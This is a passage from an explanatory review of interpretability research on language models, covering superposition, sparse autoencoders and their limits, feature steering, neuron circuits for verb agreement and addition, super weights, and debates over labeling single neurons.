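The two arrangements are equally good when each feature is present a third of the time. The triangle is better when features are less frequent than that, and much better when they are rare. Language has many rare features. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens.

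Ablation gives confusing results in such a network. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes feature 1 and reduces each of the others to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. No single-concept label would predict either result.

The neurons in this example have no nonlinearity of their own, so they aren't a privileged basis. When Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to each neuron, features began to align with individual neurons. If features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and the same network could contain both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

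Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would contain its main feature, while weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is present, because they can also occur when features are rotated relative to the neurons.

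### Changing the network

One response to superposition is to train networks that have less of it. *Softmax Linear Units* did this by replacing the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP neurons:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. If each value is then multiplied by its share, the values 4 and 1 in a layer of two neurons become about 3.8 and 0.05, while 4 and 4 become 2 and 2. A neuron keeps most of its value only if it is clearly the strongest, so spreading a feature over several neurons weakens it.

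The share of neurons that passed the blind test of strong activations described earlier rose from about 35% to about 60% in most of the models. But the change hurt performance until the researchers added a normalization step, which can amplify weak activations again. They found signs that these weak activations carried other features. Some features had become easier to find and others harder, and a test based on strong activations mostly detects the ones that became easier.

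Toy networks can avoid superposition. Elhage and colleagues removed it by penalizing activity in the hidden layer, though the networks then made larger errors. In a comment on the Elhage paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer report training monosemantic toy networks by providing more neurons, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues expect that avoiding superposition in a real network with a fixed number of neurons would make its performance much worse.

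### Sparse autoencoders

The other response is to leave the network alone and search its activations for the directions it uses. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give its two steps as:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

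Here x is the list of activations from one layer of the language model, and z is a much longer list with one number per feature. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second step adds up the active features' directions (the rows of W_dec) to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

Copying every activation would give a perfect approximation and explain nothing. In the common version that Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes, training therefore adds a penalty for the total activity of the features:

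loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. In the triangle network, feature 2 produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE that described them one neuron at a time would need a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, but with a feature that points in that direction, it needs only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the triangle's three directions over the two neurons.

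In another comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge describe testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data made from known features. The SAE learned features almost identical to the known ones. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or undertrained.

### Comparing features with neurons

Two teams got clearer results from language models in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 4,096 features. One author rated 162 features and neurons without being told which were which.

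To avoid relying on top-activating examples, the team took texts from the whole range of each feature's or neuron's activation and rated 412 parts of these ranges separately. The score, out of 14, depended on how confident the rater was in a label, how specific the label was, and how well it fitted both the texts and the words that the feature or neuron made more likely to come next. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater couldn't come up with a label, and 12 for features.

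One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron that contributed most to the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody would have found an Arabic detector by looking through the neurons.

This is much better evidence than a list of top examples, but it comes from a single rater, who was one of the authors, and from a very small model. The texts were also the same kind used to train the SAE, so the ratings don't show whether the labels hold on other data.

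In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They used OpenAI's method for automatically describing features and scoring the descriptions. SAE features scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods, but by a smaller margin in later layers.

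This comparison is less demanding because half of the excerpts used for scoring were top-activating, and because there was little reason to expect residual stream coordinates to be meaningful.

### Labels with holes in them

Grindrod looked at how Bricken and colleagues' SAE handles the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator is "growing grim about the mouth". Four features are noticeably active. The strongest responds to forms of "grow" and, more weakly, to words like "rise" and "expand". The automatic label for another describes physical actions involving force or effort, which doesn't fit the sentence. The texts that activate this feature most describe knees flexing, eyes closing and nostrils flaring, so Grindrod suggests it responds to verbs about parts of the body.

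In this case the label is wrong even for the top-activating examples. A better label would fix this, since the feature seems to have a fairly consistent meaning. Grindrod chose the word because its features were unusually clean, so the features of other words may well be harder to interpret.

Absorption comes from the way SAEs are trained, so better labels can't fix it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". If both are active at strength 1 whenever "Lily" appears, they add 2 to the sparsity penalty. The SAE can reduce this to 1 by switching off the first feature when "Lily" appears and adding its contribution to the second feature's direction. The first feature then responds to women's names except "Lily".

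The general feature's top-activating examples would all be women's names, so they wouldn't reveal that it misses "Lily". Similarly, a GPT-2 neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week ignored "Thursday". Absorption also affects ablation, because removing the general feature would leave the network's information about Lily in place.

Larger SAEs create a different problem. Grindrod, following Leask and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a small SAE with separate features for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one has to be active at a time, but it then has no feature for blue.

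This makes a feature's importance depend on the size of the SAE. If all six combinations are equally common, removing "blue" from the small SAE affects a third of the pictures, while removing "blue square" from the large one affects a sixth, even though both SAEs explain the same network. Some SAEs now have up to 34 million features, far more than the number of words in a language model's vocabulary, so we may learn little about the network from the small effect of removing one.

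Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to reduce both problems. They arrange features in groups and train the first group to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, which pushes its features to be general. Grindrod reports that this reduces absorption and the merging of features. In the sample he examined, however, the group under the least pressure to be general included a feature for "the", one of the most common words in English.

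Training the same SAE again can also produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed of an SAE with about 131,000 features. Two runs on one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A feature found in only one run could still describe something real, but neither run's features can be the only way to divide up the network's activity.

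There is less direct evidence on whether a feature keeps its meaning when the dataset changes. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of request. Classifiers that used a small number of SAE features did worse on the new data than a linear classifier that used the model's activations directly. Using features therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on unfamiliar data. But the result doesn't show that the features changed meaning, because a small group of features chosen for the task can also fail by omitting one that the new data require.

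### Features of an untrained network

A well-labeled feature may not reflect anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language. Across a range of model sizes and layers, the SAE features still got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers.

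A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, and an SAE can learn a direction for that pattern. If a feature responds only to the word "salt", the label "salt" is correct on any text, but it describes only the input, not anything useful the network does with it.

Grindrod makes a similar point by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet cut into ten columns. Many strips would be identical, and someone could rebuild all the words from a limited collection of them. We could learn about fonts and page layout from the strips, but nothing about what words mean. Similarly, an SAE's ability to rebuild a network's activations doesn't by itself show that its features are meaningful parts.

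The random-network result means that a high score isn't evidence that the network computes with a feature. Features from trained networks could still be meaningful, since they may include more abstract concepts than those from random networks and happen to get the same score. This problem affects the ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity* somewhat less, because they also depended on whether a feature's effect on the next word made sense.

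### What features do to the output

In the best-known demonstration that a feature can affect a model, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at a high value. The model then talked constantly about the bridge and even claimed to be it. Like the experiment that held the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1, this shows that the feature can influence the output but doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Grindrod notes that such steering usually needs a stronger activation than the feature would normally reach and often makes the model produce nonsense.

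Liu and Deng removed features instead. They first predicted each feature's effect from its weights alone. Multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as token-coherent if its ten most favoured tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

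Averaged over layers, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. The share depends on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set partly by inspecting features. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers passed, but more than half did in the last layer. Many early features did match particular input tokens. A label can accurately describe what activates such a feature even if the feature doesn't tend to make the model produce the same words.

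They then tested the predictions on the texts that most activated each feature. They set the feature to zero and measured the change in the score of its most favoured token. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length but wasn't token-coherent.

| Feature removed | Median change in the token's score, by model and layer |
|---|---|
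| Token-coherent | 0.8 to 7.1 |
| Matched comparison | 0.02 to 0.13 |

A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves the token's odds against other words, and a change of 0.13 alters them by about 14%. So the weights identify features with a direct effect on particular words. The test measured only a single token's score, so the small changes in the second row don't show that the other features are unimportant.

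Some features mainly affect attention, which determines which earlier words a transformer draws information from. Liu and Deng also removed features whose weights suggested that they steer attention in the next layer. Removing features predicted to direct a word's attention changed that attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features did, depending on the model and layer. For features predicted to attract attention from later words, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. A label could correctly describe every text that activates such a feature without indicating its effect on attention.

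These experiments test the effects of features more directly than most work on labels does. However, Liu and Deng removed each feature where it was most active, so they didn't measure how much removing it would hurt the model's performance on ordinary text.

Superposition also makes the connections between features misleading. In the triangle network, multiplying the weights out gives a connection of −0.5 between every pair of features. These connections exist only because three features share two neurons, even though they make it look as if feature 1 suppresses feature 2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one example. ReLU removes the connection's effect on the output when feature 1 appears alone, but when features 1 and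 2 appear together, the connection halves both.

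## Circuits built from groups of neurons

In 2026, several teams went back to MLP neurons. They started from a model's prediction, looked for the group of neurons it depends on, and tested that group by removing it and by removing everything else. Some of the groups were tiny. Removing all six neurons in one group makes the prediction collapse, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

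### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

After "The parents", a language model should favour "are" over "is". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Such a group of neurons and the connections between them are called a circuit. The team measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb by the difference between the scores it gives the two forms. They compared four versions of the model: whole, with only the circuit active, with only the circuit removed, and with all neurons removed. They removed neurons by fixing each one's activation at its average.

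faithfulness = (circuit only − everything removed) / (whole − everything removed)

completeness = (circuit removed − everything removed) / (whole − everything removed)

Suppose the score difference is 4.5 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything removed, 4.1 with only the circuit active and 0.9 without the circuit. Faithfulness, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient, is (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. Completeness, which tests whether the circuit is necessary, is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing useful is left outside it.

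Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, scored almost perfectly on both measures. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had clearly favoured SAE features, but two changes removed that advantage.

The first was to treat the activations before the down-projection, the matrix that produces an MLP's update to the residual stream, as the neurons. Earlier circuit studies had used the coordinates of the update itself. Arora and colleagues' circuits were about 100 times smaller, which they suggest is because the activations, unlike the update's coordinates, are a privileged basis. A single neuron can write to all 4,096 coordinates of the update, so a circuit built from coordinates may need thousands of them to pass on what one neuron contributes.

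The second change was a better way to estimate which neurons matter. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so researchers use the gradient, which measures how much a small change in a neuron's activation affects the output. If a neuron outputs 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its estimated contribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The estimate can be badly wrong because the gradient may vary between 1 and 3. An older method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues adopted, computes one gradient through a simplified copy of the model.

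In the copy, the nonlinear parts behave linearly. For instance, Llama's nonlinearity multiplies a number x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP fixes that factor at its value for the given sentence. RelP also freezes the attention pattern. Wherever the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting their joint contribution twice. The copy is used only to pick the neurons, and the ablations that produced the scores used the original model.

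Two hundred neurons are still a lot to interpret, and there are even more connections between them. In a separate test that started from 1,000 neurons, getting faithfulness above 80% required keeping about 100,000 connections. The task was also narrow, since the sentences follow four templates and the score compares only two forms of a verb.

A second experiment asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states.

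The groups clearly influence the answer, but they cover under a tenth of the neurons found, and the researchers chose them partly because their labels made sense. The researchers also chose each group's multiplier from between −4 and 4, which can push activations well outside their normal range. Rescaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could alone switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Its automatic description, which concerns the word "is" in text about state capitals, explains when the neuron is active but not what it does.

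### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Neurons in a group can also divide a calculation between them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and later turns 14 into February. When they took the activity that represents the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

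The addition happens largely in layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers compared the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream with the directions that carry the sum. For 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, the part of this vector along those directions was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole vector, which was the researchers' cut-off.

| MLP neurons left active in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
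|---|---|
| All 14,336 | 95% |
| All except the 28 | 24% |
| Only the 28 | 86% |

Within this layer, then, the 28 neurons are close to both necessary and sufficient. The other layers stayed intact, so the neurons don't read two numbers and produce an answer on their own. They also mattered for questions worded differently from those the researchers used to find them.

No single neuron represents 14. Each responds in a repeating cycle as the sum rises, and the neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds alike to 14, 24 and 34. The table shows what three of the clusters can tell about a sum, namely its remainder after division by the period:

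| Period | Sum 14 | Sum 15 | Sum 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 15 | 4 |

The period-2 neurons separate 14 sharply from 15 but not from 24, while the period-20 neurons do separate 14 from 24. As this account predicts, when Feucht and colleagues ablated only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

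The label for neuron 8409, from the period-10 cluster, can depend on the dataset even though the neuron's role stays the same. It reacts similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seventeen hours after 16:00 and seven months after June, because the sums (13, 33 and 13) all end in 3. Someone who collected top-activating examples from timetables would probably label it with times of day, and someone who used calendars would label it with months. BERT's neuron 221 also got conflicting labels from different datasets, but nobody has found a common role that explains both its song titles and its dated events.

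The result comes from one model and only from questions that involve addition. With only the 28 neurons active, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the group is probably missing some neurons with long periods.

### Searching without a task

Both teams began with a task that people had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, let the text determine the groups. They ran ten million prompts, mostly web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematical text, through Llama 3.1 8B in four steps:

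1. **Attribution.** For each prompt, multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate its influence on the predicted next token, and keep the five most influential neurons in each layer.
2. **Graph.** Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than chance would produce.
3. **Communities.** Use a standard algorithm to divide the graph into densely connected groups, at six levels of coarseness.
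4. **Causal tests.** On ten million new prompts, check whether removing a group changes the prediction, and whether keeping it preserves the prediction when most of the other MLP neurons in its layers are gone.

The second step has to account for neurons that appear in the lists for many prompts, since two such neurons will share many prompts by chance. If one neuron appears in the lists for 100,000 of the ten million prompts and another for 50,000, they will share about 500 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22. Sharing 510 is therefore consistent with chance, while sharing 1,000 is over 20 standard deviations above it. The researchers required an overlap at least 8 standard deviations above chance.

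To check the first step, they looked for the 28 addition neurons. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 on addition prompts, and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for weekdays.

Shilov and colleagues measured the change in a prediction as the KL divergence between the model's original and altered probabilities for the next token. It is 0 if nothing changes. If the model had been certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.053 would mean the token's probability fell to 95%, and 4.99 would mean it fell to 0.7%.

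One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Its core is six neurons in six layers. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the results were:

| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except the six and four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |

The "always on" neurons are those that ranked among the most influential on over 20% of all prompts, so the researchers left them in place. Removing six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all 86,016, perhaps because the remaining neurons change the prediction when only those six are removed.

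This label has passed tests that most neuron labels never undergo. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community was necessary and sufficient, 99.7% ended in "an". Conversely, removing the six neurons disrupted most prompts ending in "an", apart from some set phrases such as "to give you an example".

Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers removed except the "always on" ones:

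| Members of the group left active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when the other five are removed, yet removing it alone from the full group changes almost nothing. Ablating the neurons one at a time would have given all six a score near zero and missed a mechanism the model needs. Meyes and colleagues saw the same redundancy in pairs of digit-recognition units, but here it was measured across every subset of a group in a large language model.

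The single neurons were removed from a stripped-down model, whereas the figure of 4.99 comes from an intact one. An intact model has at least as many possible backups, so removing one neuron may have just as little effect there, but this experiment doesn't test that. Not all groups are redundant. In a community that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

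How much of the model's behaviour do such groups explain? With communities of up to 128 neurons, the coverage of new prompts was:

| Layers whose contribution one community explains | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

The first row uses a lenient standard, counting a prompt as covered if a community can replace the MLP in a single layer while the rest of the model works normally. With thousands of communities to try, some will pass by chance, and shuffled communities covered 3% of prompts. For the remaining 90%, the search may have missed the right groups, or the computation may involve too many neurons for any small group to perform it.

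The communities also deal mostly with local choices of wording. When a language model sorted them by function, those for formatting, common phrases and suppressing particular words accounted for about 70% of the covered prompts, while those for retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9%. The search covers only the last position in each prompt, so it would miss a computation whose neurons act at several words. The test prompts were new but came from the same mixture of sources as the prompts used to find the communities.

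### Damage without a concept

Ablation can also reveal parts that a model needs but that don't represent any topic. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues removed one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights. The model began to produce nonsense, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to roughly the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm.

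This "super weight" controls how strongly one MLP neuron in an early layer writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. It creates a very large activation that persists through later layers regardless of the prompt. Without the weight, the model assigns too much probability to common words such as "the". Restoring the activation alone recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects.

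In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su and colleagues found a larger counterpart. A mixture-of-experts model divides its MLPs into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model write repetitive, uninformative text.

Ranking components by the damage their removal causes would put these at the top, but we would learn nothing from them about months, verbs or Texas. Damage can support a label only if it is specific. The damage from removing the "an" neurons is specific because nearly all the prompts that depend on them end in "an".

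Other neurons have a clear function that concerns the output as a whole. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence in its prediction while hardly changing which words it ranks highest. Just before the output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. These neurons write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the output layer's result, so their only substantial effect is to enlarge the stream, which makes the rescaling shrink everything else in it.

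Suppose two candidate words have scores of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If a confidence neuron doubles the size of the stream, the rescaling halves the scores to 2 and 1, and the first word's probability drops to 73%, though it still ranks first. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift predictions towards or away from the most common words overall. A list of texts that activate either kind of neuron would be a poor guide to what it does.

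### One label per neuron

The circuit studies have made neurons useful again as parts of an explanation, as long as the group as a whole passes a causal test, but they have not brought back the practice of giving each neuron one label based on what activates it. Neuron 8409 would get different labels from different texts, and the neuron in layer 14 appears unnecessary until the other neurons in its group are removed.

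Some researchers now argue that most neurons can be described briefly and accurately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company also involved in the addition and community studies. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

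The result partly addresses the old complaint that descriptions based on strong activations miss what a neuron does when it is weakly active. This gap matters less if the model barely uses weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also report that most neurons have one computational role or one that far outweighs the others.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used them to judge whether a passage would activate a given neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a description such as "days of the week" would distinguish the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random ones, even if the neuron did not activate on "Thursday". A more demanding test removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

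The sparsity result looks less encouraging in larger models. The pseudonymous writer or group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
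| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers don't contradict the finding of a 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement. That circuit only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages. Here, the model had to keep predicting ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero. But the numbers do mean that even if every neuron had a perfect label, a reader would still have hundreds of thousands of labels to consider for a single token of Gemma's output.

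In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata goes further and disputes the explanation for why neurons seemed to have several meanings. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* but now thinks its interpretation of its main example of superposition, the car signal that spread into dog neurons, was wrong, because no later neuron reads the combination back out. The essay instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

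From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one job. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two topics, so the idea that a neuron's other uses are offshoots of its main job needs predictions that could fail, such as which offshoot will grow next. Even if the idea correctly explains the cause, a person who labels a neuron "iy" will still be surprised when it fires on "do it yourself".

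Neurons' outputs may be more unified than the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. In a companion study of practical uses, single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

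Older networks may also differ from current ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that AlexNet's neurons explain the network less completely and less understandably than its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most.

It is still unclear whether the new descriptions hold on unfamiliar data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on, and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A description that works on ordinary web pages could fail on any of these, including the cases where people would most want to know what a model is doing.
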